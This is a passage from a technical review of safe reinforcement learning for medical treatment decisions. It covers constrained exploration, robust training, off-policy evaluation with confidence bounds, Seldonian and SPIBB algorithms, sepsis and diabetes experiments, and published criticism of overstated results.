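The program then adjusts λ according to the episode with the largest excess. Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure settles, the resulting policy is the best one within the budget. The proof assumes that the program finds the exact best policy for each value of λ, and it does not show that training settles. For tasks unlike those in training, the evidence is experimental.

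One experiment used a 9 × 9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles. Each step onto an obstacle used 1 unit of the agent's safety budget. The agent could see only its own position. Obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. Over successive episodes, SCARED collected more reward and hit fewer obstacles, and it showed the same pattern in simulated robot tasks. With a larger budget, it took more risks and collected more reward. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget.

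Moeini and colleagues compared it with safe meta-reinforcement learning, which also trains on many tasks but adapts to a new one by updating the network's parameters. One such method, SafeMeta, earned more reward in the tasks with speed limits, but it did not reduce its violations from episode to episode or respond to changes in the budget.

In the grid, the agent discovers an obstacle by hitting it, and the budget allows for these collisions. Learning this way may be reasonable for mild nausea, which a clinic can observe and respond to, but it is unacceptable for a fatal allergic reaction.

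### Planning for the worst patient model

A policy can instead be designed in advance to work for many possible patients. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment with the drug abiraterone kills the drug-sensitive cancer cells and leaves resistant ones to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that some sensitive cells survive and limit the growth of resistant ones.

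In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors paused treatment when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its starting value, and resumed when it returned to the starting value. The median time before the cancer progressed was more than twice that of a separate group on continuous treatment. The pausing rule, called AT50, uses the same thresholds for everyone.

Xie and colleagues simulate the numbers of sensitive cells $S$ and resistant cells $R$ with

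$$\frac{dS}{dt}=r_S S\Big(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-0.95u)}\Big),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=r_R R\Big(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $u$ is 1 during treatment and 0 during a pause, $r_S$ and $r_R$ are growth rates, and $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells the body can support. Treatment cuts this capacity by 95% for sensitive cells only. The estimate α = 6 means that a sensitive cell suppresses resistant growth as much as six resistant cells do. The patient's starting cell numbers, α and the speed of growth form the hidden context. The program sees only PSA relative to its starting value and decides each month, from the whole history, whether to treat.

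The equations are a rough fit to the records of 32 patients, so the robust version trains the policy against an adversary to maximise the time without progression. There are 32 variants of the competition and growth parameters. Each month, with probability ρ, the adversary picks a variant to make the policy do as badly as possible. Otherwise, the simulator picks one at random.

The table gives the average number of months without progression for 1,000 virtual patients over at most 65 months. The number in brackets is the harm rate, defined here as the share of patients whose cancer progressed more than three months earlier than it did under continuous treatment. This comparison is possible because a simulator can run the same patient under both treatments. The last column shows the robust policy trained with ρ = 0.25.

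| Test conditions | Continuous treatment | AT50 | Policy trained on the original model | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.8 | 29.6 (28.4%) | 50.4 (0.2%) | 48.8 (0.0%) |
| Random variant each month | 16.1 | 19.0 (44.4%) | 45.7 (8.9%) | 53.3 (1.0%) |
| Adversary chooses in 25% of months | 15.7 | 17.9 (45.9%) | 39.1 (12.2%) | 46.6 (1.3%) |
| Adversary chooses every month | 12.7 | 11.7 (65.1%) | 17.5 (29.1%) | 23.3 (0.6%) |

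Robust training loses 1.6 months if the original model is right and gains more than seven months in the middle two rows. Its harm rate stays low throughout, but no constraint enforces this, because Xie and colleagues maximise time without progression and count harm afterwards. The adversary can vary only two parameters of the same equations, so the results do not cover a tumour that follows different equations.

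PSA measurement errors of up to about 20% reduce the average from 50.4 to 33.0 months for the policy trained on the original model, and to 38.7 months for the robust policy. A policy trained with such errors averages 44.5 months. Xie and colleagues suggest combining robust training with training on measurement errors where such errors are a concern.

The errors also weaken the study's one explicit safety rule, which restarts treatment whenever measured PSA reaches its starting value. A tumour can grow 20% beyond its starting size, the study's definition of progression, while measured PSA is only 98% of its starting value, so the rule does not restart treatment.

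### The first decisions for a new patient

Before a patient has responded to any treatment, all these methods rely on assumptions about the population. Baumann and Schön's method needs a setting that is safe for every type. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) estimates unknown local conditions as it runs, but it needs a default value for each one that does not depend on any observation. SCARED starts with an empty history.

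A wrong assumption also distorts what the program learns later. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the program from the dosing example, but 30% of its patients are sensitive, not the 10% the program assumes. The true average risk of the standard dose is then 32%, above the limit, but the program calculates 24% and gives the dose. After two treatments without a reaction, it calculates a 3% probability that the patient is sensitive, when the correct figure is 10%. Checks on past records before the program goes into use might reveal the difference, if they include the clinic's own patients.

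A broad assumption about patients can be safer than a precise one. Xie and colleagues also trained policies on an invented population with widely varying tumours, constructed without the 32 real patients' data. On models of those 32 patients, the non-robust version achieved 48.6 months, against 48.4 for the policy trained on a population built from them. But the invented population included the competition and growth values that all 32 models share, and a patient outside its ranges might do much worse.

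### Changing patients and moving limits

A program's information about a patient can become outdated. Suppose an ordinary patient has had four reactions to 20 standard doses, which is the expected number. The estimated odds that the patient is sensitive are then about 1 to 7,300. If failing kidneys now make the patient sensitive, a program that assumes fixed types will typically need about 20 more treatments before its estimated risk of a reaction exceeds 30%. Giving less weight to old responses would shorten the delay, but the program would be less certain about patients who haven't changed.

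*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) proposes a method, LILAC+, that changes the constraints as conditions change. Its test is a simulated car merging onto a motorway, where traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise vary. LILAC+ estimates the current conditions, predicts the next ones and applies three constraints:

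- The first sets requirements such as the minimum gap to the car in front, according to the estimated and predicted conditions.
- The second tightens these requirements when conditions are changing faster than the program has recently managed to adapt.
- The third divides what remains of a fixed total cost budget into a limit for the current step.

An action must meet all three, or a fallback replaces it. Under strong changes in conditions, the results were as follows.

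| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints already removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by a further 8%. But its detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment does not test how well the method works when it has to infer them. The paper acknowledges that safety can fail if the estimate is wrong, conditions change abruptly or no safe fallback exists.

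A limit that depends on an estimate is not an independent check on that estimate. Suppose a clinic limits expected toxicity to 0.3 for robust patients and 0.15 for frail ones. If the program mistakes a frail patient for a robust one, it applies the 0.3 limit and may choose a dose with a toxicity of 0.3, which the clinic's records would not show as a violation. With a fixed limit of 0.15, an observed average toxicity of 0.3 would count as a violation whatever type the program had assigned. A limit that changes is also harder to explain to a patient in advance, and violation counts from different periods may not be comparable.

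LILAC+ keeps the total cost budget fixed, which helps as long as the program measures costs correctly. A clinic could go further and set a maximum dose that the program's estimates could lower but never raise. That maximum would have to be 0.15 to protect frail patients whom the program misclassifies, so robust patients would lose the benefit of higher doses.

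## Learning and testing a policy on past records

A hospital with thousands of treatment records can learn a policy from them without experimenting on anyone. It can also estimate the policy's benefit and harm before using it, even though the doctors who treated those patients did not follow that policy. Researchers call this kind of estimate off-policy evaluation.

### Reweighting old records

Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20% of patients with certain test results and a low dose to the rest. A new policy would give the high dose to 60%. The records contain too few high-dose patients to represent the new policy, so each of them gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each low-dose patient gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 20 of 200 high-dose patients and 16 of 800 low-dose patients had an adverse event, the estimated risk under the new policy is (3 × 20 + 0.5 × 16)/1,000 = 6.8%, compared with 3.6% in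 the records.

The same idea works for a whole course of treatment. With $\mu$ for the distribution of starting states, the probability that policy $\pi$ produces a particular record $h$ is

$$P_\pi(h)=\mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the doctors' policy $\pi_b$ gives the record's importance weight. The starting state and the transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel:

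$$w(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The estimated cost of the new policy is the average of $w(h)$ times the recorded cost. Because of the cancellation, this estimate doesn't require a model of how the disease progresses. But the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives one record a weight of $2^{10}$ = 1,024.

If doctors in effect chose between two drugs with equal probability at each of ten visits, and the new policy always made a definite choice, a record would count only if it matched the new policy at all ten visits. About ten of 10,000 records would match, so a single death among them would add about 10 percentage points to the estimated death rate.

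Large weights can be a problem even in short courses of treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drug choices for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give similar precision, was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total.

A model can reduce this dependence on a few records. Fitted Q evaluation predicts the reward or cost still to come under the new policy, working backwards from the last decision. Doubly robust estimation combines such predictions with weights. For a single decision with context $x$, action $a$ and observed cost $C$, each record contributes

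$$\hat q(x,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}\big(C-\hat q(x,a)\big),$$

where $\hat q$ is the predicted cost. The weight now multiplies only the prediction error, which is usually smaller than the cost itself. *DeepEN* (2025), which learns feeding plans for intensive-care patients, uses this method because weights alone are often unstable. The estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, but in medical records both can be wrong.

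### Three assumptions about the records

To calculate the weights, analysts need the probability that doctors chose each treatment. Medical records almost never contain it, so analysts have to estimate it. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on chronic disease, notes that recorded treatment reflects clinicians' decisions, organisational defaults and the peculiarities of individual patients. If analysts estimate that doctors gave some patients the high dose with probability 20%, but the true probability was 10%, the patients who received it get a weight of 3 instead of the correct 6.

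The two policies must also overlap. For each kind of patient, doctors must sometimes have chosen every treatment that the new policy might choose. If they never chose a treatment, there are no records to reweight, and if they rarely chose it, the problem is nearly as bad. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) worked with diabetes and sepsis records in which a few treatments dominate. According to Rhee, they found imbalances of up to 6,400 to 1.

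The third assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, which means the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of a hospital's patients look frail to their doctors, who do not record this. Frail patients have a 20% risk of a severe event, the others have a 4% risk, and a particular drug changes neither risk. Doctors give the drug to 20% of the frail patients and 80% of the others. The event rate is therefore 7.2% among patients who received the drug and 16.8% among the rest. Giving everyone the drug would leave the overall rate at 12%, but an analyst using these records would estimate that it lowers the rate to 7.2%. More records of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 7.2% without correcting the estimate.

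### From an estimate to a safety test

An estimate below the limit can still be below it by luck. A safety test therefore compares the limit with an upper confidence bound. In the simplest case, a hospital has observed harms under the candidate policy itself, for example because one ward already follows it. If the harms of $m$ patients are independent and lie between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

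$$\bar C+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\bar C$ is the observed mean. The true mean exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. With $b=1$, δ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.10, the results for an observed mean of 0.05 are as follows.

| Patients | Margin | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.137 | Fails |
| 600 | 0.050 | 0.100 | Just passes |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.089 | Passes |

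The policy that fails the safety test with 200 patients' records may be as safe as the one that passes with 1,000, but the hospital doesn't have enough data to tell.

If another policy produced the data, each observation is a harm multiplied by a weight, so $b$ becomes the largest possible weight. The number of records needed grows with the square of $b$. It rises from 600 to about 5,400 if the largest weight is 3, and to about 630 million if it is 1,024.

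A bound based on Student's t-test is much narrower because it uses the observed spread of the data. With 10 yes-or-no harms among 200 patients, it gives about 0.076, and the policy passes. However, it assumes the average is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for rare harms. If none of 20 patients has an adverse event, the observed spread and the t-test bound are both zero. A policy with a true risk of 11% would produce such a sample almost 10% of the time, so the test would pass it about twice as often as the nominal 5%. Hoeffding's bound for the same 20 patients is 0.27.

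### Algorithms that may return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build such tests into the learning algorithm. They call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical version works as follows:

1. The user defines one or more measures of harm, a limit for each, and the acceptable probability δ of breaking it.
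2. The algorithm divides the records into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to find a candidate policy with a high estimated reward that it predicts will pass the safety test.
4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm from the second part.
5. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the existing policy stays in use.

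Writing $D$ for the data, $a(D)$ for the policy that the algorithm returns and $g$ for the amount by which a policy's harm exceeds the limit, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

As in the bandit guarantees, δ is a share of runs, not of patients, so a hospital with an unlucky dataset could apply an unsafe policy to every patient.

The held-out data matter because a search through thousands of policies tends to find one that looks safe by chance. One of Thomas and colleagues' algorithms uses 20% of the data for the search and 80% for the test. The search also uses a wider margin than the test, because a policy that only just seems safe on the search data would often fail the test.

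The user needs to recognise harm but does not need to know which policies cause it. Another application predicted university grades and measured the gap in average error between male and female students. Ordinary methods trained on records of 43,303 Brazilian students had gaps of about 0.27 grade points that disadvantaged women. The algorithms with a safety test kept the gap below the chosen limit of 0.05, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

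Strict guarantees can require impractical amounts of data. In an invented hiring example, the version of the algorithm that used Hoeffding's bound needed about 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while a version that used the t-test needed about 1,500. Thomas and colleagues call the t-test version "quasi-Seldonian" because it controls the probability of error only approximately, and they use this type of algorithm for diabetes.

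### The simulated diabetes experiment

Many people with type 1 diabetes calculate their mealtime insulin with the formula

$$\text{insulin}=\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR},$$

where a doctor chooses the personal settings $CF$ and $CR$. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the second term is 6 units if $CR$ = 10 and about 7 if $CR$ = 8.5. For the virtual patient whom Thomas and colleagues chose, the first value was close to ideal and the second often caused hypoglycaemia.

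The doctor in the simulation set a range of 8.5 to 11 for $CR$ and 10 to 15 for $CF$, and the program drew new settings from this range at random each day. After some months, the algorithm evaluated 27 narrower ranges, each a quarter the size of the original. A day's record had a weight of 4 if its settings lay inside the narrower range and 0 otherwise, so 180 days gave about 45 usable days for each candidate. The constraint was that a new range must not increase hypoglycaemia, with δ = 0.05. Because there were so few candidates, the algorithm tested them all on the same data and used a stricter error probability of 0.05/28 for each bound.

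Over 200 trials, the algorithm never chose a range that increased hypoglycaemia. It sometimes found a solution after one month, frequently after 100 to 150 days, and almost always after 180. A comparison algorithm without the constraint always changed the settings, and with little data it often made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. After about 75 days, the comparison algorithm's choices were safe at least 95% of the time. The safety test therefore delayed changes by roughly one to two and a half months beyond that point.

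These results also relied on a rough second simulator, which made the estimates less noisy. Without it, the algorithm sometimes chose a harmful range, though in far fewer than 5% of trials.

The experiment meets all three assumptions by design. The probabilities were known because the program drew the settings itself, every candidate lay inside the original range, and the draws did not depend on the patient's condition. Ordinary hospital records have none of these advantages. Each simulated day also started independently of the day before, so each day needed only one weight instead of a long product of weights.

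The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* repeats the exercise with a different virtual patient and simulator. In 100 trials at each of ten amounts of data, the algorithm again never broke the constraint. It found its first solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to find one in every trial. The limit on hypoglycaemia came from 5,000 simulated days under the original settings, data that a real clinic would not have.

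At first, the toolkit's algorithm could choose a range of any size, and it tended to choose small ranges that contained only a few recorded days. With so few days, a range can look excellent by luck. The developers tried penalising small ranges, but this did not fully solve the problem, so they fixed the size at a third of the original.

### Keeping to the baseline where data are thin

A Seldonian algorithm accepts or rejects a whole policy, whereas safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) changes existing practice only where the data are good enough. In its basic form, SPIBB leaves the probability of taking an action in a given state unchanged unless the records contain more than a set number of examples of that action in that state.

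Suppose doctors treat a certain type of patient with drug A 70% of the time, drug B 25% and drug C 5%, and the records contain 700, 250 and 50 such cases. If a drug needs at least 100 cases before the new policy can change how often it is given, the policy must keep giving drug C to exactly 5% of these patients, however good or bad the drug's results look. It can divide the other 95% between A and B in any proportion.

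A softer version limits the total change, counting changes to uncertain actions more heavily:

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)\big|\le\epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the patient's state and $e(x,a)$ is a bound on the estimation error. The bound shrinks as data accumulate. If the bounds for drugs A, B and C are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40 and ε = 0.1, the policy can move all of drug A's share of patients to drug B, but at most 22 percentage points of that share to drug C.

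*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) extends the soft version to several rewards, with harms entered as negative rewards. The user assigns a weight to each reward, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. It also requires the new policy to perform at least as well as the baseline in every state and for each reward, in a model fitted to the records. A large gain in survival therefore cannot make up for an increase in side effects, even if the weighted sum would be higher.

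The theorem permits a loss of up to $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ on each reward, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is ten times $v_{\max}$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at these settings. The experimental evidence is better. On 100 random grid worlds with hidden pits, the tuned method met its target of doing worse than the baseline on at least one reward in fewer than 10% of runs, even with only ten recorded episodes. It also improved on the baseline by more than an alternative method that used importance weights and a held-out test.

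Satija and colleagues then applied both methods to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The first reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The second penalised any combination of treatment and patient state that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. The table shows doubly robust estimates for policies optimised only for survival.

| Policy | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
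|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| No safety constraint | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Importance weights with a held-out test | 66.0 | 13.4 |

If we ignore the slight discounting, a score of 97.7 would mean that almost 99% of the patients survived, compared with 82% under their actual doctors. Better doses of fluids and vasopressors are very unlikely to have prevented more than nine in ten of the deaths that occurred. More plausibly, the estimate is so high because the unconstrained policy favours treatments about which the records contain little information.

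Clinicians usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 patient states. An unconstrained policy recommended them in 562 of those states, often in large doses, while a SPIBB policy that weighted both rewards equally recommended them in 93. Satija and colleagues warn that their results do not mean the policies are ready for intensive care.

Deleting rare treatments from the records is not a good alternative, because unusual patients may need some of them. When Satija and colleagues deleted treatments with fewer than 100 examples, the unconstrained method's survival score fell to 11.3.

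Unknown probabilities are also a problem for SPIBB, because it assumes that one known baseline policy produced the data. Later work allows this policy to be estimated, but learning from the records of many doctors with different habits remains an open problem.

Conservative Q-learning, a popular method for learning from records, instead lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare or absent in the data. Nambiar and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may then mostly repeat what doctors often do, even when something else is better. They resample the records so that rare treatments appear more often in the training data, and report better estimated outcomes. Resampling makes the algorithm more likely to choose a rare treatment, but copying five patients' records a hundred times adds no new information about that treatment.

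### Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning

A policy can choose treatments that are common in the records at every step and still lead patients into conditions that the records rarely cover. For example, each small increase in fluids may be common, while the total volume after two days is not. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with two kinds of constraint.

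The first constraint, called a guardian, limits how often a policy may enter combinations of patient state and treatment that are rare in the records. A classifier estimates how densely the records cover each combination and marks those below a threshold as outside the data. Each predicted visit to a marked combination adds to a running total, and the policy must keep the expected total below a limit. The second constraint covers medical harm. In the sepsis application, it concerns oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

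Both are needed because familiar care can be harmful, and a poor model can wrongly predict that unfamiliar care is safe. Before any patient receives treatment, the guardian restricts which policies the program may learn, whereas a shield checks doses at the bedside.

Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive-care stays from the same public database that Satija and colleagues used. Every four hours, the policy chose a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose. The reward at each step was 1 divided by the SOFA score, which measures organ failure.

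| | Clinicians | Guardian only | Guardian and medical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated mortality | 6.32% | 2.32% | 1.38% |
| Average total reward | 73.5 | 112.3 | 111.0 |

In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Yan and colleagues report that the full method's estimated mortality is 78% lower than the clinicians' and its reward is 51% higher. Most of the improvement appears with the guardian alone. Two otherwise identical methods without it had rewards below 8, and their doses almost never matched the clinicians'.

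No patient received treatment under any of these policies. The program started from a real patient's condition, let the policy choose a dose, and predicted the next condition from similar cases in the records. It repeated these steps until the simulated patient died or the course ended at about three days. The mortality estimate is the share of simulated patients who died within that time, so it leaves out later deaths.

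The policy also trained in a simulator of the same type, built from the same database. If the simulator overestimates the benefit of a dose, the policy learns to choose that dose, and the evaluation then scores the policy too highly because of the same error. The comparison of COPS with clinicians in the ACCORD data had this weakness too. An evaluation with a separate model would be more convincing, but if it used the same records, its estimates of treatment effects could still be biased by doctors' unrecorded reasons for their choices.

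Lowering a SOFA score from 2 to 1 increases the reward by 0.5, while lowering it from 12 to 11 increases the reward by less than 0.008. A policy can therefore gain far more reward by improving the scores of patients who are nearly well than by improving the scores of those in the greatest danger.

Yan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a policy within a tightened limit is, with high probability, safe and close to the best available. The theorem about the guardian covers a type of classifier that was too slow for the full dataset, so the experiments use an approximation. The error bound also shrinks extremely slowly when there are many variables, and this application has 13 for the patient and two for the doses.

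### A sedation study

*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies offline learning to anaesthesia for burn patients aged 65 or over. Propofol can lower blood pressure dangerously, and adding a little ketamine may reduce the amount of propofol needed. The policy adjusts the doses of both drugs within strict safety limits and leaves the decision to a clinician when its predictions are too uncertain.

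The main dataset contained only 614 episodes of anaesthesia. The estimated share of time with blood pressure in the target range rose from 62.3% under recorded care to 71.8% under the learned policy, and the share of patients who needed vasopressors fell from 27.0% to 18.4%. The policy broke the safety limits in 0.0% of cases, compared with 4.2% for a version without constraints. The limits are built into the policy, so few violations were to be expected. Even if each episode counts as an independent test, finding no violations in 614 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%.

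Yuan and colleagues also set aside 206 episodes for validation, some from other hospitals and some from later years. This is a stronger check than a random split of one hospital's records because it can reveal whether a model works only where it was trained. But the improvements are still predictions, and the reward includes a forecast of interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether suppressing inflammation during surgery helps these patients. They present the system as preparation for prospective trials and do not recommend it for routine use.

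### Published criticism of the estimates

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, claiming that it improved expected survival in sepsis. According to *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Jeter and colleagues later found that the policy depended on how the developers had grouped patients into states. They attributed part of its apparent advantage over clinicians to the evaluation method. Satija and colleagues report that another group found the learned model recommended implausibly aggressive treatment.

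Two of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and Faisal, also co-wrote a preprint on the evaluation problem that year, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The field still has no agreed standard, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, describes evaluation as largely inconsistent across studies.

Rhee's stroke study shows how an apparently solid result can disappear. The policy chose among six drug combinations for preventing further strokes. Its reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 to 6. Fitted Q evaluation scored the policy 0.0069 higher than the physicians, equivalent to about 0.04 points on the disability scale, with a p-value of 0.048. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the difference to 0.0101 and lowered the p-value to 0.0002. A standard check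 suggested that only very strong unmeasured confounding could account for the difference.

Disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee trained a model to predict this disability from information available before treatment. The model accounted for 70% of the variation, and Rhee used only the remaining variation as the reward. With this correction, the difference fell from 0.0069 to 0.0033. With the same correction for early deterioration, the difference fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025. Neither corrected difference was statistically significant. In a similar analysis of disability after one year, the difference went from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

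Rhee's explanation is that sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and also have worse outcomes, so a reward that still reflects initial severity can make this pattern look like an effect of treatment. In a perfect evaluation, the correction would leave the policy's advantage unchanged, because both policies treat the same patients and subtracting a number fixed before treatment lowers both scores equally. The 75% drop therefore suggests that much of the original advantage came from errors in the evaluation. It does not prove that the policy has no benefit, since Rhee estimates that the correction may also remove up to about 27% of a real treatment effect, though that is too little to account for the whole drop.

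The choice of evaluation method matters even more. Many studies report the value that the learning algorithm predicts for its own policy. Across about 450 training runs in the stroke data, this prediction was 5 to 131 times the value given by fitted Q evaluation. The cause is the same selection effect that leads learning algorithms to underestimate harm. Rhee recommends confirming every result with fitted Q evaluation and checking it against a method that does not use reinforcement learning. Rhee also notes that three highly cited clinical papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, do not report the check with fitted Q evaluation.

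### What a passed test does not cover

A test on past records applies only to patients like those in the records. The earlier drug has a risk of 2% for patients with healthy kidneys and 18% for those with poor kidneys. If a fifth of the recorded patients have poor kidneys, the average risk is 5.2%, and with 1,000 cases the upper bound on that risk would be about 9.1%, within a 10% limit. At a specialist hospital where 60% of patients have poor kidneys, the same policy has an average risk of 11.6%. The hospital could reweight the records to match its own patients if the records include kidney function. Reweighting would not correct for a new formulation of the drug or a change in how nurses monitor patients.

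The error probability also applies only to a single planned test. Suppose a team gets "No Solution Found", adjusts the reward and tries again on the same held-out records. If it tests 20 unsafe policies this way and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Dividing δ by 20 solves the problem if the team fixes the list of policies beforehand, but then the policy with an observed harm of 0.05 across 1,000 patients has an upper bound of 0.105 and fails. With the same observed harm, it would need about 1,200 patients to pass.

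Few teams report how many versions they tried. Research groups also use the same public intensive-care databases, and methods that happen to do well on them are more likely to be published. Testing on new records from the same database does not fully remove this advantage.

Hospital records can miss some harms, such as complications in patients who go home early. If 20% of patients leave before anyone records their outcome and 5% of the others suffer harm, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) studies this problem in sepsis records, some of which are cut short by early discharge. It uses a model of why patients leave to give more weight to complete records that resemble the incomplete ones. The correction is only as accurate as that model, and it requires known outcomes for at least some patients. If the hospital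 never asks anyone about memory problems after sedation, for example, tests on its records cannot detect that a policy doubles them.

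## What safety costs, and who bears the cost

A safety limit reduces benefit in two ways. It rules out some beneficial doses because they are too harmful, and this loss would remain even if the clinic knew every effect exactly. In the DURABLE data, for instance, the tightest limits reduced the benefit by about a seventh in this way. The limit also forces the clinic to withhold safe treatments until it has enough data to certify them. Regret measures only this second loss, which depends on how much experimentation the limit allows and on how many similar patients the clinic has already treated.

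### Little slack leaves little room to experiment

Slack is the gap between the threshold τ and the cost $c_0$ of the safe action. In the earlier lottery, τ was 0.10, the new drug's cost could be as high as 0.30, and a slack of 0.05 limited the new drug's share to 20%, so the clinic has to treat 500 patients to observe 100 on the new drug. With a slack of 0.01, the share falls to 0.01/(0.30 − 0.09) = 4.8%, and the clinic needs 2,100 patients.

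Small slack can do more damage when the limit applies to the chosen action and the clinic experiments with intermediate doses. A dose 4.8% of the way from the safe dose to the new one changes average toxicity by 4.8% of the full difference, while in most models the noise stays the same. The number of patients needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so cutting the step from 20% to 4.8% multiplies that number by about 18. Dragazis and Pacchiano's dose model avoids this problem because its noise shrinks with the dose.

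In the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues for a limit on the chosen action, the price of safety is a factor of $1+(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ in front of $d\sqrt T$, where $r_0$ is the safe action's reward. Writing $s$ for the slack, they also prove that for every algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least the larger of two terms:

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{8e^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-r_0}{21\,s^2}.$$

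The first term is the regret from learning $d$ weights, which arises with or without a limit. The second term comes from the limit and contains the squared slack. The table uses a million decisions, five weights, $r_0$ = 0.4 and τ = 0.10. One unit of regret is the largest benefit a single patient can get.

| Slack | Largest share for the new drug | Multiplier for the reward confidence set | Worst-case regret of any algorithm, at least |
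|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 25 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 121 | 286 |
| 0.005 | 2.4% | 241 | 1,143 |

If the slack is as small as $1/\sqrt T$, worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per patient never shrinks. For larger slack, the upper and lower bounds differ because the upper bound multiplies a growing term by the slack factor, whereas the lower bound only has a separate term that stays constant as $T$ grows. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square is the best possible. Their simulations, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, agree with the theory that learning is harder under a lower threshold.

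Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, find that safety adds a similar burden when the aim is only to identify the best treatment. Their algorithm needs extra trials for a phase of forced exploration.

Over several visits, a great deal depends on whether the limit must hold exactly. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider a program that learns for a while and then returns a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ visits, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ patients are enough if the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε. Learning without any limit takes about as many. If the returned policy must obey the limit exactly, the number is about

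$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where ζ is the slack of the safest possible policy. For 12 visits and ζ = 1, that is 144 times as many patients.

The extra factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$ arises because the program, to be sure of obeying the limit, plans for a limit that is lower by some margin Δ. It can meet the lower limit by giving the safest policy to a share Δ/ζ of patients, each of whom may lose up to $H$ units of benefit. To keep the average loss below ε in the worst case, Δ must be below εζ/H, so the program has to estimate the costs to within εζ/H. With ε = 0.6, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.05 instead of 0.6, and this twelvefold increase in accuracy takes 144 times the data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a matching lower bound for a discounted version in which the program may try any treatment in any state. The zero-violation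 guarantee covers only the returned policy, so patients treated during learning can still face costs above the limit.

### The price of a floor relative to existing practice

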